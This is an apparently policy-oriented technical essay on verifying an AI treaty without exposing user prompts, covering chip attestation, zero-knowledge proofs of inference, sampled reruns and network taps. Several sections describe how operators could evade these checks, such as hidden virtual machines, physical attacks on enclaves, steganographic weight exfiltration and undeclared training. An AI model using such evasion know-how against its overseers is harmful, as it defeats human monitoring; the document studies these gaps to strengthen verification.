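Gloria Z argues that privacy and verification, which people treat as opposites, both require knowing exactly what software is running. A user needs to know this to verify that the operator can't read her prompts, and an inspector needs to know it to verify that the operator is serving the approved model. Inspectors could therefore check how the system handles data without looking at the data. Companies also have a commercial reason to build such systems, so a treaty would not depend entirely on equipment that governments force them to install. The post gives its author's views, not necessarily MIRI's.

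The argument works well for checking one machine's software, but less well for measuring how much computing a chip has done. Chips have performance counters, which record low-level activity and could show whether a provider's declared workload is plausible. But the counters can also reveal secrets about the data in use, and according to Meta, Nvidia's protected mode locks the GPU counters for this reason. An inspector would then lose a useful way to check the declared workload.

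Public measurements would help people notice if a later government made providers run software that reports prompts to the police, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to refuse it. This seems a stronger objection to a treaty that forces every provider to use such machines than to one that lets providers choose them to avoid handing over text.

Gloria Z is optimistic about the approach but concludes that auditing the hardware is the biggest problem. Reviewers can read and rebuild a program, but they cannot easily open a finished processor and confirm that it contains only what its maker says.

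### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation depends on a few companies, chiefly AMD, Intel and Nvidia, that put secret keys into chips or certify them. Anyone who holds such a key, or can get a false one certified, can sign a report for software that never ran, even without the chip. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the manufacturer, which is reasonable for many business customers but not for rival states.

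If China inspects an American data centre that uses American chips, it has to worry that the US government has made the chip maker sign false reports. If the United States inspects a Chinese data centre that uses American chips, China has to worry that the chips leak prompts, since it already suspects some American chips of containing backdoors. Chinese chips would ease that worry, but the United States would then have to worry about false reports.

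Requiring evidence from several hardware makers would make it harder to forge. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent makers about the software those parts run. Under a treaty, makers would have to be in different states to count as independent, because one government might be able to pressure both Intel and Nvidia. A second signature does less to protect confidentiality, because a processor with a hidden flaw can leak the prompts it handles regardless of what another company's chip signs.

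Open hardware addresses the problem more directly. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products. Experts from both sides could examine a design before a treaty took effect. They would still have to confirm that the factory built exactly that design, and outsiders would find the manufacturing hard to examine. The parties could also base each chip's identity on tiny physical differences that arise in production, so the maker would not have to insert a secret key.

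### When the owner attacks the machine

In ordinary cloud computing, a data centre's owner uses locks and cameras to keep thieves away from the servers. Under a treaty, the owner is the party most likely to attack the servers, and it can take as long as it wants.

In 2025 several academic groups showed that someone with physical access to a protected processor can defeat its protection by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered keys used to sign attestations. An operator with such a key could make a machine running a forbidden model appear to run the approved one. AMD and Intel do not promise protection against such attacks.

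The usual reply is to put the servers in enclosures that resist tampering or at least record it. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions research on detecting interference through the hardware's physical properties. Inspectors would not need an unbreakable enclosure if they could reliably tell afterwards that someone had opened it. But data centres regularly replace failed parts, so inspectors would have to attend repairs or check the seals after each one. They would also need to know that nobody had altered the chips before the enclosure was sealed.

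A more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would combine the enclosure with a security processor next to each AI chip. This processor would monitor the chip's work and could block anything that broke the agreed rules, which the parties could update later. Inspectors would receive confirmation that the rules were in force without needing the underlying data. Gloria Z notes that the literature on such proposals stresses their long lead times. The security processor would also be a valuable target, since anyone who could change its rules might shut down another state's chips.

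### Models that need many chips

A model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. The protected area has to include all 25 GPUs and the connections between them. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that current systems are typically not suited to the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Meta acknowledges that when several of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs share a model, the fast links between them are not encrypted, so someone might intercept user data there. Meta says two things reduce the risk: the links are very fast, and no equipment for tapping them is on sale. This would offer little protection against a state that can build its own equipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs support encryption on these links.

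Google says it already runs its latest Gemini models privately on its own chips, with protection comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. Model size therefore no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle to keeping prompts private. But Google designs both the AI chips and the hardware used to verify them, so an inspector would again depend on the company being inspected.

Another approach keeps the prompt in a small protected machine and the weights on ordinary GPUs. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, Talaria, which they describe in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. The protected machine adds a secret random mask M to its data E and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights W and returns EW + MW. The protected machine then subtracts MW, which it can work out from values prepared in advance without knowing W. In a toy version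 with E = 3, M = 4 and W = 5, the GPU receives 7 and returns 35, and the protected machine subtracts 20 to get EW, which is 15.

The attacks that Huang and colleagues tested reconstructed over 97.5% of the text fragments without the mask and 1.34% on average with it. The mask did not change the model's output. Their design assumes that the cloud company may try to read the data but will follow the procedure. The weights are also outside the protected area, so attestation of that area would not show an inspector which model the GPUs had used.

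### Machines the inspector never sees

The operator can comply on every machine it discloses and cheat on another. On a server that runs an approved protected virtual machine, the operator can start a second one with a different model, and neither can detect the other. The first would continue to produce valid attestations.

Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of this capacity went undetected, it would provide 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 in about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, though it is only about a twentieth of the estimated computing that went into GPT-4.

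Inspectors could keep a list of chips similar to Apple's hardware list, require an attestation from every chip on it, and check whether any chip identity appears in two places. They would still have to confirm that the list was complete, for example by comparing it with sales records and counting the chips on site. The list also would not reveal a second program running on a chip that had already given a correct attestation.

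A memory test might show which model is running without exposing prompts. Inspectors could request a quick calculation that uses all of the declared weights. If the weights were not already in the GPU's fast memory, it would return the result too late. Inspectors could also fill the remaining memory with random data and query that data, which would leave no room for another model during the test. Neither step requires anyone to read a prompt, although the operator would have to pause users' requests or move them to another machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to build verification on such tests, partly to avoid replacing existing hardware.

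According to the workshop summary, reports from trusted chips (attestation) are probably insufficient on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. Measurements from outside the chips, such as power use, should be more robust against some kinds of manipulation, according to the same summary. Attestation may already be enough for an honest company that wants to prove it is not cheating.

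## Can a cryptographic proof identify the model without exposing prompts?

Rival states that cannot agree on a chip maker to trust could use proofs of inference instead. The provider produces a file showing that a model it has committed to gave a certain output for a certain prompt. Inspectors check the file on their own computers, with software they can write themselves. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that no other way of verifying inference both relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check the result later without the weights.

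Researchers have built cryptographic proofs of model identity mainly for customers, who may worry that a provider has switched them to a cheaper model. Those customers already know their own prompts, whereas a treaty inspector must check the model without learning what users asked.

### From commitment to proof

Suppose the woman who asked about her brother's epilepsy drug uses a provider that offers proofs.

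1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. If the safety testers checked proofs against the same commitment, inspectors later know that it belongs to the tested model.

2. The woman sends her question and gets an answer.

3. A program called the prover runs the same calculation again and records every intermediate result. Engineers call this record the trace. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), Solberg's trace contains about 600 billion numbers.

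4. The program commits to the trace, so the provider can no longer change it.

5. The program must then answer random questions about whether the numbers in the trace fit the model's equations. It derives the questions from a hash of its own commitments, so the provider cannot pick easy ones and no inspector has to be online.

6. The answers go into a file, which is the proof. The verifier works out the same questions and checks the answers.

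A verifier can check billions of numbers with a few random questions because of a property of polynomials, which are formulas such as 3z² + 5z + 1. The prover encodes long lists of numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree for at most d values of z. If the verifier picks z at random from N possible values, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. With d = 10^12 and N = 2^124 (about 2×10^37), that limit is about 5×10^-26. Real systems combine many such tests. Solberg calculates a total error of 2^-103 for Sable, or about one in 10^31.

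The statement that the provider proves has the form

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, W is the committed weights, and F is the exact calculation the model performs. The random seed r, which the provider did not choose, determines which word the model outputs when several are possible.

### What the customer knows and the inspector must not

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but it does not hide the statement itself. A treaty would therefore need a proof of a different statement from the one customers check.

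| | Customer | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The model behind commitment C gives answer y to prompt x | The model behind commitment C gives the answer behind commitment A to the prompt behind commitment P |
| What the verifier knows | C, x and y | C, A and P |
| What stays secret | The weights | The weights, the prompt, the answer, and the random numbers used in A and P |

The newest systems include the customer's prompt in the statement being proved. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that anyone with the question, the answer and the fingerprint of the weights can check a proof from FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. Sable proves that a committed model produced a given text from a given prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, also makes the request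 and the visible response part of the public statement. Earlier work had similar priorities. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, aims to keep the model's parameters private.

Hiding the prompt as well looks feasible. Song's design already hides the model's reasoning and the part of its input that contains the provider's own instructions. The same method could in principle hide the user's text. The prover would then also have to show that the hidden text matches commitment P, by proving a hash calculation. Solberg measured about 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block for the main part of such a proof. At four bytes a token, a prompt of 4,096 tokens fills 256 blocks, so this part would take less than a millisecond. Solberg has not measured how long the rest of the hash proof takes, but it would have to take far longer than the main part to matter beside the 92.5 seconds that Sable needs to prove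 4,096 tokens of inference.

If the prover disclosed only cryptographic commitments to the prompt and the answer, a foreign inspectorate could probably receive the proof without receiving personal data. Engineers would still have to prevent indirect leaks. Anthropic warns, according to Infobae, that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights. It might also reveal something about a hidden prompt. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce it not depend on secrets. A treaty could require the prover to pad every prompt to a standard length and release all proofs at fixed hours.

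An intelligence agency might also object that a disloyal employee could try to hide secrets in a proof, which is a large file of random-looking numbers. The agency's security officers would find that hard to rule out, because the randomness is what makes the proof zero-knowledge.

### FlashProve

FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

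Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's openly available model with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, an Nvidia GPU, then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

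At its average rate, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens with the same model, according to Infobae.

It still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison covers only prompt processing. Models read text much faster than they write it. In Solberg's tests of a different model, a standard serving program read about 9,000 tokens a second and wrote about 540. The overhead would therefore be lower relative to a complete request with a long answer.

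FlashProve has limits that would matter in an inspection. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 English words, so a hospital letter of several pages would be too long. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Solberg notes that by default a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. A dishonest provider could use another model to generate the rest of the answer. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, and Ticong reports that this did not measurably affect speed.

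Anthropic's team also proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the working code match one another. States could reduce the risk of a mismatch by writing their own verifiers from the published specification. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research project, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that no laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

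### Why the proof covers a slightly different model

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it processes together. The effect is usually tiny, but if it changes one token, it can change all the text that follows.

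A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so FlashProve and Sable apply their proofs to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. This version behaves similarly to the original but not identically. According to Solberg, the most likely next token in FlashProve's whole-number version differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4% in another.

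Anthropic took 192 replies produced by ordinary floating-point inference and scored them against the integer model, without generating full proofs. Ticong reports that none of them matched the integer model's preferred token at every position, so a check that required a complete match would have rejected them all, even though they came from the right model. This is roughly what one would expect. If the models disagree at 6.8% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, the probability that a 100-token reply matches completely is 0.932^100, or about one in 1,100.

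Inspectors could accept near matches, but they might then also accept a slightly retrained model, such as one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Alternatively, the provider could serve the integer version of the model to everyone. The treaty's safety tests would then have to use that version too.

The integer version may also be less accurate. Solberg's version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions and did 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Users might barely notice such a loss, but a provider would object if its foreign competitors did not have to accept it.

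### Sable and the leak of closed weights

Sable's proof covers more of each answer than FlashProve's. It includes every generated token, the random choice of words and the point where the answer stops, whereas FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as serving the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices.

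But Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values calculated from the weights and the text. Each value is like an equation with the weights as unknowns. A few equations reveal little, but enough of them determine every weight. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 19,000 proofs. At 1,000 checks a day, inspectors could reconstruct the model in about 19 days, which would give a state's rivals the kind of dangerous model the treaty was meant to control.

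The proof exposes prompts sooner. When the prover handles several requests together, the proof reveals all their prompts to everyone who checks it. Replacing the prompt in the statement with a commitment would not solve this, because the values in the proof would still depend on the prompt's text. Solberg therefore recommends Sable in its present form for auditors of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Standard techniques can hide each kind of leaked value, but nobody has yet combined them with Sable's way of processing a large model in pieces.

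### FlashProve-Next

Song's proposal tries to avoid the integer version. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model, and software records intermediate results without changing them. After the model answers, a prover commits to these results and proves only a random selection of the steps. For each selected step, the proof shows that the result is within the expected rounding error, so small errors do not add up over the whole calculation.

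Song gives another reason to reject integer versions. If an honest provider sometimes cannot produce a proof because the ordinary and integer models disagree, each failure depends on hidden values and so reveals something about them. Song argues that any nonzero rate of such failures lets an observer learn secrets after enough requests. Under a treaty, a failure would also raise suspicion, and inspectors would want to see the prompt to resolve it.

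This approach gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every response, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Even this guarantee requires the proof to cover 315 randomly chosen samples, because the design assumes a cheating provider could retry with new random numbers up to 2^64 times. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. If an outsider, such as a treaty inspector, supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its results, 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

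Song excludes several kinds of cheating from the guarantee, including small changes to the output by a provider that has done all the computation. This exclusion is reasonable for customers, because the proposal is meant to catch providers who skip computation to save money. A state hiding a forbidden model may not care about saving money. It could run the approved model to produce acceptable proofs and let the forbidden model choose a few decisive words in each answer.

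The prototype is also far from the scale of current services. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Maverick has over 600 times as many. Song lists showing that the newest version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge as an open problem.

### Cheaper statistical checks

Other researchers give up certainty to reduce computation. Full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query even for models with billions of weights, so Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace them with a lightweight method based on sampling. *TOPLOC* (2025) goes further and stores only a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier who has the model runs the text through it and checks whether the results match the fingerprint closely enough.

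Such fingerprints work with ordinary floating-point models, but Song notes that the verifier needs the weights and the plain text. The fingerprints would therefore cut the cost of an inspection without making it more private, unless the comparison ran on a machine that released only the result. Inspectors should not see raw intermediate results either, because Huang and colleagues' attacks on unmasked data recovered nearly all of the text.

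*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead builds its checks on methods that let a provider answer a prompt it cannot read. One method splits the data between several computers so that none of them holds the readable text, and another computes directly on encrypted data. If a provider never had readable prompts, inspectors could not obtain them from it. But both methods are much slower than ordinary inference, and the provider would have to use one of them for every request, including those that nobody checks.

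### What it would cost to prove one request in a million

A treaty need not require a proof for every answer. Inspectors could pick some of the provider's commitments at random and request proofs only for those. If proving an answer takes k times as much computing as serving it, and inspectors pick a fraction f of all requests, the additional computing is k × f times that used for serving. With k = 95 and f = one in a million, that is 0.0095%, about the same as Baker and colleagues' rough estimate for storing the logs.

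For a provider that answers 100 million requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's measurements give the following figures:

| | Proving every request | Proving one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs a day | 100 million | 100 |
| Work for H100 GPUs | About 10,800 running all day | One for about 16 minutes a day |
| Size of the proofs | About 1,900 terabytes a day | About 1.9 gigabytes a day |
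| Work for the inspectors' processors | About 20,000 running all day | One for about 28 minutes a day |
| Time until the provider needs a new commitment to the weights | About 4 hours | Several centuries |

If a forbidden model handled 1% of requests, 100 checks a day would have about a 63% chance of including one of its answers on the first day and about 95% within three days. Even 1,000 checks a day would add less than 0.1% to the provider's computing.

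As with any random check, the inspectors must choose which requests to check after the model has answered, so the provider has to keep every prompt until they have chosen. If they chose every hour, the provider could delete nearly all the text within the hour. FlashProve processes 24 requests at a time and takes a little under four minutes per group, so the provider would not have to keep the selected records much longer.

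If answers are selected for proof at random, a provider that uses FlashProve or Sable would have to serve the integer version of the model to all its users, because any answer might be selected. Solberg's serving program wrote text as fast as a standard 8-bit version of the model when it handled one request at a time, but only 79% as fast as that version when it handled 32 at once. A provider handling 32 requests at once would therefore need about 27% more GPUs to write the same amount of text, and the extra GPUs would cost thousands of times as much as the proofs. Better software would probably reduce the difference, because part of it comes from Solberg's program using older GPU routines.

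Long prompts are another difficulty. Sable needed 72 of its GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory to prove 16,384 tokens, and some users submit whole books. If a treaty exempted requests that were too long to prove, a state could run a forbidden model on long documents.

### Requests and chips outside the proof

A valid proof covers only one declared request. Song describes it as showing that the prover has a record of a correct calculation, and any GPU could have performed that calculation. So a state could run its forbidden model in one data centre and generate valid proofs for its public chatbot in another.

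Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions that regulators might use proofs to check a company's promise to devote a certain amount of computing to some purpose. Proofs suit such a promise because they can show that the company did at least that much work. A limit on computing is harder to verify because no number of proofs can show that a company did nothing else. Inspectors would still have to count the chips and compare their hours with the declared work.

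Proofs of inference also would not reliably reveal training. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are ordinary inference, so each could have a valid proof. Inspectors might become suspicious if the provider kept committing to new weights, but a dishonest provider could leave the requests used for training undeclared.

Users could help expose requests missing from the list sent to the inspectors. The provider could give each user a receipt containing the commitment to her request, and her app could check that the list includes it. If it didn't, she could report the omission without revealing her request. But the staff of a secret government programme would have no reason to report that their own requests were missing.

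## Can inspectors rerun a sample of requests without learning what users wrote?

Rerunning a recorded request, called recomputation, takes about as much computing as answering it once. A cryptographic proof takes at least 40 times as much even with the newest systems, and far more with older ones. Rerunning also works with the model the provider serves, so nobody needs to make a version of it that uses only whole numbers. But some machine has to read the prompt, and whether inspectors learn what users wrote depends on who controls that machine and what information can leave it.

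### A recorder on the network cable

A provider that declares its own requests could leave some out. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that intercept the traffic on a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Suppose the woman who asked about her brother's epilepsy drug uses a provider with these taps.

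1. Her encrypted question reaches the data centre. The provider's gateway decrypts it and passes it through the device to the model.

2. The device hashes the data and sends only the hash to the inspectors.

3. That hash travels along an optical fibre that splits the light in two, so the provider receives an exact copy of everything the inspectors receive. It recomputes the hash from its own records to confirm that nothing else has left.

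4. The answer goes out through the same device, which hashes it too. The provider keeps both texts.

5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The provider has to deliver the matching data to a separate machine, which reruns the request. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the provider fails the check.

Because the device hashes everything that passes, the provider cannot omit a request as long as the cable is the only way in and out. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor the building for hidden radio signals and signals on the power lines.

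The device also overwrites the parts of network messages that could carry a hidden code, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and if one side chose them alone, it could use them to send signals. Both sides therefore commit to random numbers before revealing them, then combine them.

Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading traffic, but nobody has tested this design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

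The taps also create privacy problems. A simple version hashes fixed groups of network messages, regardless of where one request ends and another begins. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, that inspectors might then have to open a whole interval of traffic to find one complete request. Other users' text would enter the rerunning machine with it. The provider could reduce this exposure by supplying an index of which hashes belong to which request.

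Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to recheck old records with newer software, because a cheater cannot prepare for tests that don't exist yet. This would help verification, but the provider would have to keep readable text for years, which would be very hard to defend under EU law. Deleting everything outside the day's sample would give up this advantage.

Services like Apple's and Tinfoil's pose another difficulty, because they keep users' data encrypted until it reaches a protected machine. The tap would therefore hash encrypted data, and the provider would have to store the keys so that the rerunning machine could read the data later. But these services promise that the operator never holds the keys.

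### How many requests would inspectors have to rerun?

If inspectors rerun each request with probability f, and n of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If inspectors rerun one request in a million and three million records are false, they have a 95% chance of rerunning at least one false record. A provider that answers a billion requests a day would expose about 1,000 of them to the rerunning machine. Three million false records are 0.3% of that day's traffic, so a provider that secretly served another model to one user in 300 would probably fail a check within a day.

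By the formula, small violations are much harder to catch. If a weapons project needed 10,000 answers from a forbidden model, the inspectors would have about a 1% chance of catching it. They would almost certainly catch it if they checked one request in 1,000, but then a million requests a day would enter the machine.

If an intelligence agency makes 50,000 requests a day and the machine reruns one in a million, it reruns about 18 of the agency's requests a year, which might be tolerable. But if the agency used a forbidden model for everything, the inspectors would need about 60 days to have a 95% chance of noticing. At one in 1,000, they would need less than two hours, but the machine would rerun about 18,000 of the agency's requests a year.

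### Why honest reruns can differ

All these figures assume that a rerun reliably separates true records from false ones. Rounding errors make this harder, because they depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

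Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far a recorded answer is from what the declared model should have written. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common serving software adds a random number to each score and outputs the token with the highest total. If the inspectors know the seed that generated the random numbers, they can reproduce them exactly. For each token in the answer, the rerun then calculates

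δ = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c)

Here s is a token's score, g is its random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The token in the provider's record is c, and the token the rerun selects is v. If c and v are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the next word in the woman's answer could be "tired", with a score of 6.00, or "irritable", with 5.90. With T set to 1, adding the random numbers 0.20 and 0.31 gives totals of 6.20 and 6.21, so the provider's model writes "irritable". In the rerun, rounding raises the first score to 6.02, and "tired" has the higher total, 6.22 to 6.21. The words differ, but δ is only 0.01. A different model would more often choose words that trail by a wide margin, and the average δ over a few hundred tokens would show this.

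When a model reruns a request, one different word would normally change the rest of the answer. DiFR avoids this by feeding the recorded answer to the model and checking each token given the recorded text before it. The model can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to four bits per weight from the proper version almost perfectly. A variant called Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal results, needed only two tokens. However, the provider has to save the fingerprints, and they don't show whether the provider chose the tokens properly.

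Karvonen and colleagues had more trouble when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. For one Qwen model, they could then barely distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. Such a small change would rarely matter to a treaty. But a check that tolerates ordinary noise could also miss a much more serious change, such as a light retraining that removed a model's refusals, if the retraining changed most scores only slightly.

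Tolerance also means a provider could hide a message in its answers by choosing between two almost equally likely words. Drawing on related research, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a check of this kind still lets through about 0.1 bit of hidden information per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is their worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer.

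Researchers have more recently tried to make reruns match exactly. Cankaya argues that this requires a record of the GPU type, the weights, the software versions, how the provider divided the work among its chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. If recording that number is enough, the rerun can be done without the other users' prompts from the same batch. Cankaya has demonstrated the approach on a small Qwen model, with software that is not yet efficient. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives the same result regardless of what else is in the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed.

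*EigenAI*, a paper from the company Eigen Labs, describes a commercial system that combines exact reruns with privacy. The operator publishes an encrypted log of requests and answers. Anyone may challenge an entry, and a trusted execution environment then receives the key, reruns the request and compares the results byte by byte. For a treaty, the system would have the same weakness as attestation, because rival states would have to trust the same chip maker. A public archive of encrypted prompts would also attract attackers, who could read the prompts if they later obtained the keys.

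### If the inspectors trust the machine

Inspectors would learn most from a machine they had built themselves. They could examine the program the provider claims to have run, confirm that it doesn't change the weights, compare the weights with those of the tested model, and decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. But the woman's question, the analyst's reports on the submarine base and the provider's trade secrets would enter a machine the host has no reason to trust.

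The host can lock the machine in a room without a network connection and watch what comes out, but some signal may escape through heat, sound, radio waves or the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to push such hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Whether that is good enough depends on what the host wants to protect:

| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit a second |
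|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | About 250 years |
| A day's sample of 1,000 prompts, each of 3,000 bytes | 24 million bits | Under 7 hours |
| One prompt of 3,000 bytes | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
| Whether an analyst's prompt mentions the new pier | 1 bit | A thousandth of a second |

A limit that protects the weights therefore does not protect prompts. Cankaya similarly argues that a few kilobits may be tolerable at the provider's own servers, where the aim is to prevent large secret projects, but even a few bits from the rerunning machine could matter. But that machine might fit in three server racks, so guards could protect it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

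Cankaya's design also avoids relying on a single machine. It puts at least three in a sealed room inside the host's data centre: one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three receive the same records, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation, as long as a small, simple computer that it trusts compares the results. The AI chips never receive the answer that the provider recorded, so tampered chips can't copy it.

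A malicious machine could still send a signal by disagreeing on purpose. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit to the inspectors, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to allow before an investigation begins. They could also release only one combined result a day for all 1,000 records. Leaking a whole prompt at one bit a day would take about 66 years, though one bit could still answer a yes-or-no question about the pier. If a day's result were a fail, the inspectors would not know which record had caused it unless the machine also released that record's hash.

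### If the host controls the machine

The host could instead run the machine itself, with the inspectors' taps on its cables. Prompts and trade secrets would stay on hardware the host trusts. The inspectors would see the hashes and sizes of the machine's inputs and outputs, and how much computing the rerun took. They could not read the program, so they would need a rule they could enforce from these facts alone.

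*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes such a rule for distinguishing inference from training. A workload is compartmentalized if it divides into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Inference naturally has this form. The host freezes a copy of the weights and the software, and the machine has to reproduce each sampled output from that copy and the small input. If it succeeds, the original output did not depend on any training done on the chips after the copy was frozen.

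A rough calculation shows why a large training run would fail. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens needs about 2 terabytes of text, a million times as much. The developer could divide the run into steps with no more text than a prompt, but each step also needs the updated weights from the previous step. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the other numbers carried from step to step could take up 10 terabytes, about five million times the size of the prompt.

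Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass, even with a training method designed to evade the rule. They don't claim the same for small adjustments to an existing model, which may change only a few million numbers.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could use 95% of its computing, all under verification, to generate a model's attempts at tasks, and secretly do the rest of the training with the other 5%. Each attempt would be genuine inference, so it would pass the rerun check. Inspectors could limit how often the developer replaces the frozen copy of the model, but ordinary product updates also require replacing it. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

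This approach also requires the rerun to reproduce the original output exactly. DiFR can accept a near match because the machine doing the rerun has both texts, but an inspector who sees only hashes cannot tell one changed word from a completely different answer.

In principle, a host-controlled machine could also help inspectors check that the model is the one that was safety-tested. If the safety testers had hashed the same frozen copy of the model and its software, the inspectors could check that the machine loaded exactly that copy. They would also need to be sure that the machine's memory held nothing else. They could never learn from the machine what the model was used for, since that depends on the text.

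Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a check that needs no reruns. It combines slow links between small groups of chips, like those that Scher and Thiergart propose, with a router that sends requests to the groups at random. The random routing makes it harder to coordinate a training run across the groups. No one has to store or read prompts for this check, but it does not show which model is running.

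### A data centre that both sides verify

In a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues include among their options enclosures whose hardware and code both sides verify. A jointly verified data centre would apply the idea to a whole building. Experts from both states would examine the machines and software before any confidential data arrived, so neither side would have to accept a machine that the other had built alone. Providers would then send their sampled records there.

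The chips are the weak point. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, also from Oxford, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A factory can sabotage a chip without adding components by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and an update cannot repair the flaw.

Nuclear arms control offers a modest precedent in CIVET, a system that analyses radiation data from a warhead with jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives inspectors only a yes or a no. But Cankaya writes that three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides trust failed for anything beyond extremely simple chips. Large language models run on some of the most complex chips in existence, so a joint data centre would probably need several sets of machines that check one another, as in Cankaya's sealed room, rather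 than one set that everyone trusts.

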